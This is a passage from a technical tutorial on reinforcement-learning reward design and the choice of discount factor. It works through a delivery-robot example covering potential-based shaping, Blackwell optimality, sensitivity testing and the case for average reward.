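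Bowling and colleagues replied that such preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, because what is best in the second corridor depends on what happened in the first. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. Bowling and colleagues answered that the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal defined over histories can't distinguish them. This seems a fair reply if the designer cares about results, but it wouldn't satisfy somebody who wants a guarantee about what the agent would do in an emergency that can't occur in the model.

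Adding the missing history to the state fixes the corridor problem, just as it fixed the battery problem in the previous section. If the state records which side the robot chose first, a reward for matching that choice is Markov.

Some attitudes to risk also require memory. Bowling and colleagues considered an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its objective is the average total minus a weight times the variance, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better when the weight is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

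The need for memory can also arise when every individual objective is Markov. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagined an agent that either works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two values gives these totals:

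| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table and makes the same plan, so it plays forever and gets the worst total of the four.

However, the two discounts shift the balance between the objectives over time. Today the agent gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, but when tomorrow comes it gives both a weight of 1. Pitis proved that no Markov method of combining objectives avoids this shift in general, given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency and the condition that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The balance does not shift if the discounts are equal.

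If the objectives have different discounts, the agent can store one number per objective in the state and update it with that objective's discount. On the second day, the stored weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This makes the agent consistent by having the weights from its first day determine its choices on every later day. That seems sensible for a procrastinator but much less attractive for a machine that serves several generations of people. Pitis suggested letting the influence of old weights fade over time.

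### Goals that break the other axioms

Extra memory doesn't help when the owner can't compare two outcomes at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this objection to completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. A small bonus for one option should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but it doesn't settle a choice between justice and mercy. A reward function always sets an exchange rate between such values, even if the designer doesn't believe there is one.

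The robot has to do something, so its designer must make each choice anyway, but this doesn't mean that one fixed exchange rate should govern them all. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommended that researchers know what the axioms exclude and be open to other ways of describing goals, but didn't ask them to abandon scalar rewards.

Hard limits conflict with independence. Suppose the owner wants as much reward as possible with at most a 10% risk of a stranding. Plan A earns 5 with no risk and plan B earns 10 with a risk of 20%, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays safely in the depot and earns nothing. Plan B then has a risk of 10% and an expected reward of 5, compared with 2.5 for plan A, so she prefers B. A reward with a penalty for stranding never produces this reversal, because the penalty lowers a plan's value in proportion to its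 risk instead of setting a limit. Bowling and colleagues gave a similar example and showed that constraints can break continuity too.

In the Allais paradox, another violation of independence, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble with a higher average payoff, but choose the gamble when the chances of winning each shrink in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues replied to such evidence that the axioms apply to goals, not to the behaviour of people pursuing them. This reply helps less when a designer has to infer the goal from people's choices.

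A preference for randomness is harder to classify. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Researchers often add a bonus for unpredictable action, which appears to break the axioms. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps the independence axiom for chance events in the environment but drops it for the agent's own randomisation, and the bonus then follows from the modified axioms.

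In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with multiple objectives, risk aversion or conditions on what could happen. Bowling and colleagues neither affirmed nor rejected the hypothesis, and the two papers seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about which goals the hypothesis should cover. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several alternatives that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic, which states rules about the order of events. A Markov reward is attractive because standard planning and learning algorithms work with it directly.

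### Adding hints without changing the goal

A reward can express the right goal and still be hard to learn from, for instance if the robot earns nothing until it completes a long delivery. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are small bonuses for progress, but these easily go wrong. Suppose a robot one metre from a customer earns 2 for the delivery, which ends the task, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every metre it moves closer. Delivering now earns 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and then forward forever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74, so the robot never delivers.

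Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is bounded and γ < 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and no policy can affect the starting state. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same derivation and points out that it holds whatever the transition probabilities are.

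For the robot near the customer, let Φ be minus the distance in metres. Stepping back earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. After discounting, the first such cycle adds 0.19, so a loop can earn a bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. But stepping back and forward for ever yields a total bonus of exactly 1, the same as delivering at once, so the delivery's own reward of 2 makes delivering the better choice.

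Shaping lowers every optimal Q-value in a state by Φ(s). If the low-battery state has a potential of 10, the Q-value of recharging falls from 21.03 to 11.03 and that of working from 13.47 to 3.47, so the gap between them doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any transition-based bonus not derived from a potential can change the optimal policy in some MDP. If a designer can assume nothing about the transitions and rewards, the only safe changes are potential-based shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

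When a task can end, the designer should normally set the potential to 0 in every terminal state. Otherwise the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) may depend on when and where the agent finishes, and this can change which policy is best.

Preserving the optimal policy doesn't guarantee good learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which can be a bad one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step forward gives a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava gives 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0.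 The discounted bonuses add up to 1 over a whole episode whether it ends at the goal or in lava, but a learner that hasn't yet discovered the goal's own reward sees only the large bonus for stepping into lava.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number c to every reward does not change which policy is best in a process that never ends, because every return rises by c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1−γ). If the delivery robot receives 1 more at every step, including steps on which it is stranded, all its values rise by 10. Recharging on a low battery is then worth 31.03 and working is worth 23.47, so the robot still recharges. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding a constant as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ−1), which is −10 here.

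In a task that ends after N steps, the constant instead adds c(1−γ^N)/(1−γ), which depends on N. A positive constant therefore rewards delay. If the robot near the customer earns an extra 1 per step without any shaping, delivering is worth 3 and waiting forever is worth 10.

Adding a negative constant to every reward favours finishing early, even if finishing is a disaster. Suppose the designer ends the task when the delivery robot is stranded, instead of leaving it to earn 0 for ever. With the original rewards, this makes no difference. If the designer then subtracts 2 from every reward, perhaps to account for the cost of electricity, working earns 2 and recharging earns −3. Always recharging on a low battery is worth 21.03 − 20 = 1.03. Always working on a low battery satisfies V = 2 + 0.45V, so it is worth 3.64, and the best policy is now to work until the robot is stranded. The best policy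 changes once the designer subtracts more than about 1.68.

The designer can prevent this by adding c/(1−γ) instead of c on the final step. The delivery robot must then lose 20 instead of 2 on the step that strands it, the same discounted total as if it stayed stranded and lost 2 at every step forever.

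## Choosing the discount factor

The final penalty for a stranding is 2/(1−γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and would be 200 at γ = 0.99. The robot's other values are similarly sensitive to γ, so its designer ought to have a reason for choosing 0.9, but many designers don't have one. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of how different fields handle delayed rewards, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observed that reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor as a setting picked for computational convenience.

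A designer might discount because the owner is impatient, the task might end, an endless sum has to converge, or the model is unreliable far ahead. These reasons can lead to very different values of γ, and the need for convergence alone doesn't determine which value to use.

### Impatience

The owner may simply prefer rewards sooner. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption plans. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) resolved technical problems in his analysis.

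The theorem relies mainly on two conditions. Initial-tradeoff independence means that the way a person trades today's consumption against tomorrow's doesn't depend on what she will consume after that. Stationarity means that if two plans have the same first day, removing that day and moving the rest one day earlier doesn't change which plan she prefers. There are also some technical conditions, including one under which the sufficiently distant future hardly affects her preferences. Together, the conditions hold exactly when she ranks plans by a discounted sum of utilities, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The factor has to be below 1 because otherwise a change a million days from now would matter at least as much as the same change today.

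By the theorem, a person's preferences determine γ uniquely, so the designer can find it by asking her. If she is indifferent between a reward of 9 now and a reward of 10 one step later, γ is 0.9. Stationarity then requires her to be indifferent between a reward of 9 at step 100 and a reward of 10 at step 101. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the most critical condition empirically. People violate it, and the violations led economists to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

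### The chance that the task continues

Now suppose the owner isn't impatient at all, but the city may withdraw the robot's permit. After every step, this happens with probability 1−γ and ends the task for good. The risk is the same whatever state the robot is in and whatever it does. The robot receives the reward r_t only if the task has survived t chances of ending, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

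E[r_0] + γ E[r_1] + γ² E[r_2] + …,

where r_t is the reward the robot would receive at step t if the task were still running. This is the expected discounted return.

The Bellman equation gives the same result. Multiply every transition probability by γ and assign the remaining 1−γ to an end state with a value of 0:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ_{s'} γT(s, π(s), s') V(s') + (1−γ) × 0.

Taking γ outside the sum gives the usual equation. The calculations are the same whether γ = 0.9 stands for impatience or for a 10% risk of losing the permit.

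If γ is the probability that the task continues for another period, a designer can estimate it. The expected number of rewards is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon is also the expected length of the task. For γ = 0.95 this is 20 periods, though *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 because it doesn't count the first period. When several independent risks could end the task, γ is the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one. With a 3% risk of losing the permit and a 2% risk of theft, γ is 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) combines a person's own risk of death with the risk of human extinction in the same way.

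Such risks often justify very little discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process sampled once an hour that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. But according to Tannira and Bettencourt, people and animals discount at rates 10 to 100 times higher than mortality alone would predict.

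The equivalence fails if the risk depends on the state or the action, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out. Stranding is such a risk. If the designer deleted the stranded state and lowered γ to compensate, the model would apply the same risk to recharging as to working, and a robot that never recharged would appear to earn 4 at every step with no extra risk. The risk of stranding therefore belongs in the transition function, while the risk of losing the permit can go into γ.

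Using a fixed γ also assumes that the risk is known, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains. Suppose the owner thinks the chance of surviving each step is either 0.5 or 0.99, with equal probability. The weight of a reward one step away is the average, 0.745. But between steps 10 and 11 the weight shrinks only by a factor of 0.989, because a task that has lasted ten steps is almost certainly the safer kind, so no constant γ fits both numbers. The paper shows that averaging over a suitable spread of risks gives exactly the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use to describe human choices.

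### Making the sums converge

Discounting keeps the return finite and makes the Bellman operator a contraction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Each time a planner applies the operator, any two different sets of value estimates move closer together, so only one set can satisfy the Bellman equation.

Without discounting, the equations for the best values can have many false solutions. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) gives an example equivalent to this one. From room A, a robot can leave for a final reward of 2 or walk to room B for no reward. From room B, it can only walk back, also for no reward. With γ = 1, the most it can earn from either room is 2, and the equations are V(A) = max(2, V(B)) and V(B) = V(A). Setting both values to 2 satisfies them, but so does setting both to 1,000, because each room's value is calculated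 from the other's. With γ = 0.9, the equations become V(A) = max(2, 0.9 V(B)) and V(B) = 0.9 V(A), and the only solution is V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 1.8.

Ensuring convergence is a good reason to use some discount, but it is little help in choosing the value, because a factor of 0.2 ensures convergence as well as 0.9999 does. Discounting can also conflict with the purpose of the model. Baldan and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate when the reward represents the probability of eventually meeting some requirement. For such cases they propose a dampening factor that fades as the computation proceeds.

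### Limiting the damage from an inaccurate model

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down. It survives each step with probability 0.98, but the owner has few records and estimates 0.99. The true value is 1/(1−0.98γ) and the estimated value is 1/(1−0.99γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 33.6 and 50.3, so the model overestimates the value by 50%. At γ = 0.9 they are 8.47 and 9.17, an overestimate of only 8%.

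An owner who cares about returns at γ = 0.99 may get a better policy by planning at 0.9. A lower planning γ reduces the loss from limited data but increases the loss from giving too little weight to real late rewards. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this trade-off for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. A lower γ therefore suits small datasets and datasets that cover the relevant situations poorly.

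The paper also proves that lowering the discount is equivalent to being pessimistic about the model. The survival argument helps explain why. Planning with γ = 0.9 is the same as planning with γ = 0.99 while assuming a 9.1% chance, at every step, of entering a state with no further rewards (0.99 × 0.909 ≈ 0.9). That assumption is pessimistic as long as the rewards are positive. If the robot loses money at every step, ending early reduces its losses, so lowering γ makes the planner more optimistic.

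*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several temporal-difference learning algorithms, reducing γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that discourages fitting noise. These algorithms repeatedly move the estimated value of a state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the paper's experiments, the benefit of reducing γ depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution, and how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

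A discount chosen for this reason is part of the learning method, not the goal. The owner can raise it as she collects more records, but more records would not reduce a real 10% risk of losing the permit. She should also judge the resulting policy using the γ that reflects her actual goal.

### Horizons and time steps

Converting discount factors into numbers of steps makes the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 easier to picture. The half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, is ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps.

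| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Delay that cuts the weight to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps |

In each row, the steps beyond the effective horizon still carry between 35% and 37% of the total weight. However, the effective horizon is an optimal time to collect a reward that has size t at step t and can be collected only once. Waiting from step t to step t+1 multiplies the reward's discounted size by γ(t+1)/t, which is greater than 1 as long as t is less than γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the agent should collect at step 9 or step 10, which are equally good, and at γ = 0.99 it should collect at step 99 or step 100.

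All of these numbers are in steps, so the time they represent depends on the length of a step. If a new step is δ times as long as the old one, the discount factor should become γ^δ, the rule that *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses. For example, if the delivery robot's steps last an hour and the designer wants it to decide every 15 minutes, γ should rise from 0.9 to 0.9^(1/4) = 0.974. The half-life is then 26.3 steps, which is still 6.6 hours. If the designer leaves γ at 0.9, the half-life falls to 1.6 hours.

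Rewards that accrue over time need rescaling too. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) multiplies them by the length of the time step, so earnings of 4 per hour become 1 per quarter-hour. To match the hourly version exactly, the reward would have to be 1.04 per quarter-hour, because the later quarters of each hour are now slightly discounted. A one-off payment, such as a fee for completing a delivery, stays the same.

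The usual return gives the first reward a weight of 1, which is slightly inconsistent because, in a continuous process, the agent has earned that reward only by the end of the first step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) corrects this by multiplying the whole return by γ. The correction doesn't affect the choice of policy when all steps have the same length, but it can when their length varies.

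### Where the robot's best policy changes

For a robot with a low battery, solving the Bellman equations with γ left as a symbol gives

V(low) = 8/(2−γ) if it always works, and

V(low) = (9γ−2)/((1−γ)(2+γ)) if it always recharges.

| γ | Always work when low | Always recharge when low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 6.15 | 5.31 |
| 0.8 | 6.67 | 9.29 |
| 0.9 | 7.27 | 21.03 |
| 0.99 | 7.92 | 231.10 |

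At γ = 0.5, the robot should work until it strands itself. Recharging gives up 5 of immediate reward, and at this discount the extra work it makes possible is worth less than that. The optimal policy gives a charged robot a value of 7.11, so recharging once and then following that policy is worth only −1 + 0.5 × 7.11 = 2.56.

Setting the two formulas equal and simplifying gives γ² − 28γ + 20 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is 14 − √176, or about 0.73. The robot should work when γ is below this value and recharge when γ is above it. At this value, the effective horizon is just under four steps.

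A designer who moves to 15-minute steps and leaves γ at 0.9 may not notice that the hourly discount factor becomes 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, roughly the level at which running the battery flat becomes the better plan. Working on a low battery can still be the right choice. If the robot really had a 50% chance of losing its permit after every step, saving the battery for later would be a waste.

### Blackwell optimality

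The robot's best policy is the same for every discount factor γ above 0.73 and below 1. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. In his summary, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, he describes treating the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward.

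Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, and solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the two formulas for the robot. Two such functions are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many states and stationary deterministic policies, so there are finitely many crossings in total, and one of them is the last before 1. Beyond that crossing, the ranking of policies in each state no longer changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

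The robot's range has two segments, but in other models the best policy can switch back and forth as γ rises. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Another gives nothing immediately, 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². Below γ = 0.25, the immediate reward is better. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the delayed action is better because the −8 is discounted more heavily than the 6. Above 0.5, the loss brings the delayed action's value below 1, and the immediate reward is better again. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate like this at any chosen set of points, provided the model has enough states.

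The example has a third action, which is worth 1 at γ = 0.75 and less than 1 at every other discount factor. A planner that solves the model at 0.75 might return this action, although it is not Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point beyond which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which in this example is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

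No value of γ is high enough for every model. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a general upper bound on the threshold from the number of states, the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. For the three-state robot, it guarantees only that the threshold is at least 10^−30 below 1, while the true threshold is 0.73. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improved the bounds, but some models do need a γ extremely close to 1. The paper cites constructions with n states in which 1/(1−γ) must be of the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a million for 60 states. The running time of many standard algorithms grows with 1/(1−γ), so choosing a γ very close to 1 to be safe can make them slow.

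### Rewards that arrive only at the end

In many tasks, the agent gets a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, and the designer wants the highest probability of success. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) worked out how much discounting distorts this goal in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted return is γ^H times the probability of success. This factor is the same for every policy, so discounting doesn't change their ranking.

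If an episode can end early, success at step T is worth γ^T, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90% of the time at step 100 and a hasty one succeeds 60% of the time at step 10. At γ = 0.99, the careful policy is worth 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.33 and the hasty one 0.6 × 0.904 = 0.54, so the agent learns the hasty policy.

When no episode lasts longer than H steps, discounting removes at most a fraction 1−γ^H of the probability of success. To keep this bias within ξ, it is enough to choose

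γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

For a bias of at most 5% over 100 steps, this gives 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995. At that discount, the careful policy is worth 0.86 and the hasty one 0.60. The agent ranks two policies correctly whenever their probabilities of success differ by more than ξ. The effective horizon at 0.9995 is 2,000 steps, 20 times the length of the task, so a horizon equal to the length of the task would be far too short. A discount of 1 removes the bias, and the return stays finite because the episodes end.

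### Experiments with learning agents

For an agent that learns with a neural network, a higher γ can bring the objective closer to what the designer wants and still produce a worse policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained agents to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm as it ran, found that larger discount factors helped with long-horizon planning but made learning less stable. The best choice also depended on the reward function. A higher γ consistently improved performance with two of the reward functions, especially on problems of size 100 or more, but tended to reduce it with a third, which shifted the rewards.

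*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three discount factors (γ) on simulated maze tasks, with eight training runs for each and a million training steps per run. The best value across all tasks was 0.99. On one large maze, the success rate was 65.9% at γ = 0.98, 87.0% at 0.99 and 50.8% at 0.995. Results also varied more at 0.995, with a standard deviation across runs of 21.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 at 0.99. However, the method also uses γ to set how many steps its training examples span. At 0.995, the average span is 200 steps, as long as a whole recorded episode in some of the datasets, so many examples had to be cut short. According to the paper, part of the drop in success may come from these shortened examples rather than from discounting.

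In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Routing in Cloud Networks* (2025), a routing agent became more stable as γ rose from 0.90 to 0.96 and less stable above that. This result comes from a single application, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.96 in others.

*Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Its agent builds formulas for predicting stock returns, and the researchers tried discount factors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 on data for 300 large Chinese companies. Both training methods did best at γ = 1. A lower γ rewarded the agent for finishing early, so it wrote shorter formulas and missed more complex ones that might have predicted better. Adalat and colleagues described the same bias towards haste.

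These results don't support a default discount factor. They are consistent with the view that lower discount factors help when long-range estimates are noisy and hurt when the agent can end the task itself, but each result comes from testing a few discount factors on one type of task.

### Testing sensitivity to γ

A designer who has picked a discount factor can check how much depends on it:

1. Write down the reason for discounting and the length of a step, and convert γ into a half-life in hours or days. An owner who can't say whether 0.9 is right may know at once whether 6.6 hours is.
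2. Choose a range of plausible values and space them by effective horizon, not by γ itself. Horizons of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps correspond to discounts of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99.
3. Solve the model at each value. For every important state, record the best action and the gap between its Q-value and that of the next best action. A shrinking gap can reveal a nearby switch before the action changes.
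4. Where neighbouring values give different actions, try values in between until the switching point is clear. Agreement between neighbours doesn't rule out a switch and a switch back. In a small model, the designer can solve for the crossings exactly, as with the robot's quadratic. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a more general method, based on linear programming, that finds every segment, but they knew of no available implementation.
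5. Compare the resulting policies on a measure that doesn't involve γ. Values at different discounts are not comparable, since 231.10 at γ = 0.99 and 21.03 at γ = 0.9 describe the same robot behaving in the same way. Over 1,000 steps from a full battery, a robot that recharges when low earns about 2,330 on average, and one that keeps working earns about 16 before it is stranded for good.
6. If the agent learns from data, repeat the training several times at each value and report the spread. Make sure that nothing else in the method changes with γ.

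For the delivery robot, the test shows that recharging is best at every discount factor from about 0.73 up to 1. Two owners who disagree about whether γ should be 0.8 or 0.99 can therefore use the same policy. An owner who expects to lose the permit within two or three steps needs a different policy.

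## Deciding whether to discount at all

An owner who may soon lose the permit has a reason to discount, but many owners don't. A data centre needs cooling for years, and its owner may care as much about next year's electricity bill as about this month's. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argued in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting is the wrong approach to learning in continuing tasks, which are tasks that never end. Their other examples are routing internet packets and managing warehouse inventory.

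### When no policy is best everywhere

A finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy, one that is best in every state, provided the agent can choose each state's action separately. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, which means a formula or neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Changing the agent's action in one state then tends to change its actions in others. The agent usually can't represent the policy that is best in every state, so it has to look for the best policy it can represent.

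Suppose a courier robot alternates between a warehouse and a shop, spending one step in each. At either place it can handle boxes or parcels. It earns 3 for handling boxes at the warehouse, 3.1 for handling parcels at the shop, and nothing otherwise. The robot should handle boxes at the warehouse and parcels at the shop, but its controller can't tell the two places apart, so it has to do the same thing in both. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at the warehouse and always handles boxes earns 3 on every second step, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9²) = 15.79. The other values are calculated the same way.

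| Policy | Value at the warehouse | Value at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Always boxes | 15.79 | 14.21 |
| Always parcels | 14.68 | 16.32 |

Each policy is better in one place and worse in the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because handling boxes more often always raises the value at the warehouse and lowers it at the shop. So none of the policies this controller can follow is optimal under the usual definition. Naik and colleagues argue that this is normal under function approximation.

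### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

The natural repair is to combine the state values into a single number. One way is to weight each state by d(s), the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. Write P(s, s') for the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s' in one step, and r(s) for its expected reward in s. The fractions satisfy

d(s') = Σ_s d(s) P(s, s'),

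because the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the agent arrives there. Now take the Bellman equation, V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s, s') V(s'), multiply it by d(s) and add up over all states:

Σ_s d(s) V(s) = Σ_s d(s) r(s) + γ Σ_{s'} [Σ_s d(s) P(s, s')] V(s').

The expression in square brackets is d(s'), so the last sum is the same weighted value that stands on the left. Moving it across gives

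Σ_s d(s) V(s) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d(s) r(s).

The sum on the right is the average reward per step. The courier spends half its time in each place, so the weighted value is 15 for boxes and 15.5 for parcels, ten times their average rewards of 1.5 and 1.55. A different γ would change this factor but not the ranking, since the factor is the same for every policy. An owner who weights states this way has an undiscounted goal, whatever γ she chooses.

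Not every discounted algorithm maximises the average reward. Q-learning is designed to find the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and that action depends on γ. In an example from Naik and colleagues, going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after a delay of five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start and the 2 arrives on the fifth, then going right earns twice as much per step. But the 2 is weighted by γ⁴, so the agent goes left unless γ is above 0.84. Blackwell's result guarantees that a high enough γ would fix this. Naik and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how high is enough, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

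### Starting from a fixed state

The designer can instead weight states by where the agent starts. If d_0(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_s d_0(s) V(s).

This gives every policy one number, so any two policies can be compared, even if they are approximate. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this objective. It is standard in the theory of policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases J. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore overstated, because discounted learning is an optimisation problem once somebody specifies where the agent starts.

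Naik and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that it gives too much weight to the start of the agent's life, when the agent may never see its starting states again. The courier example shows how this can affect the choice of policy. If the robot starts at the warehouse, J is higher for boxes than for parcels, at 15.79 against 14.68, but only because boxes bring in 3 on the first step. From the 62nd step onwards, a robot that handles parcels has always earned more in total. Starting at the shop would reverse the ranking, and so would raising γ above 3/3.1, or about 0.97.

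Discounting gives early rewards more weight, which is sometimes appropriate. Paternain, Bazerque and Ribeiro (2020), in *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes*, describe a line of states numbered 0 to 10, where an agent earns 1 per step once it reaches state 10 and stays there. Starting from state 0, an agent that always moves right arrives after 10 steps, while one that chooses its direction by coin flip takes 110 on average. Both have an average reward of 1, but the agent that always moves right has the higher discounted value from state 0, as it should.

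Fixing the start state also makes learning less convenient. Paternain and colleagues point out that the usual way to estimate the gradient of J, the direction of steepest increase, requires returning the system to its starting state for every new estimate, which is awkward for a machine in continuous operation. They proved that, for the class of policies they studied, following a gradient computed at a later state also improves the value at the start, so the agent can learn without restarting.

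Widely used algorithms avoid the inconvenience in a less principled way. The exact gradient weights a visit at step t by γ^t, but Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) observed in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually leave this factor out while still using discounted values. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) says it isn't, and recommends viewing the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient.

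The practical damage may be small. Wang and colleagues proved that when a policy has separate parameters for each state, the usual update still converges to the optimal value under fairly standard conditions. For more general policies, they showed that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. They also cite experiments in which PPO did better on some tasks without the missing factor than with it. The case against discounting is therefore strongest as a point about goals, because an owner who doesn't care when rewards arrive should not evaluate policies by a number that depends on their timing.

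### Average reward

The alternative that Naik and colleagues recommend is the average reward, the long-run reward per step:

g = lim_{N→∞} (1/N) E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{N−1}].

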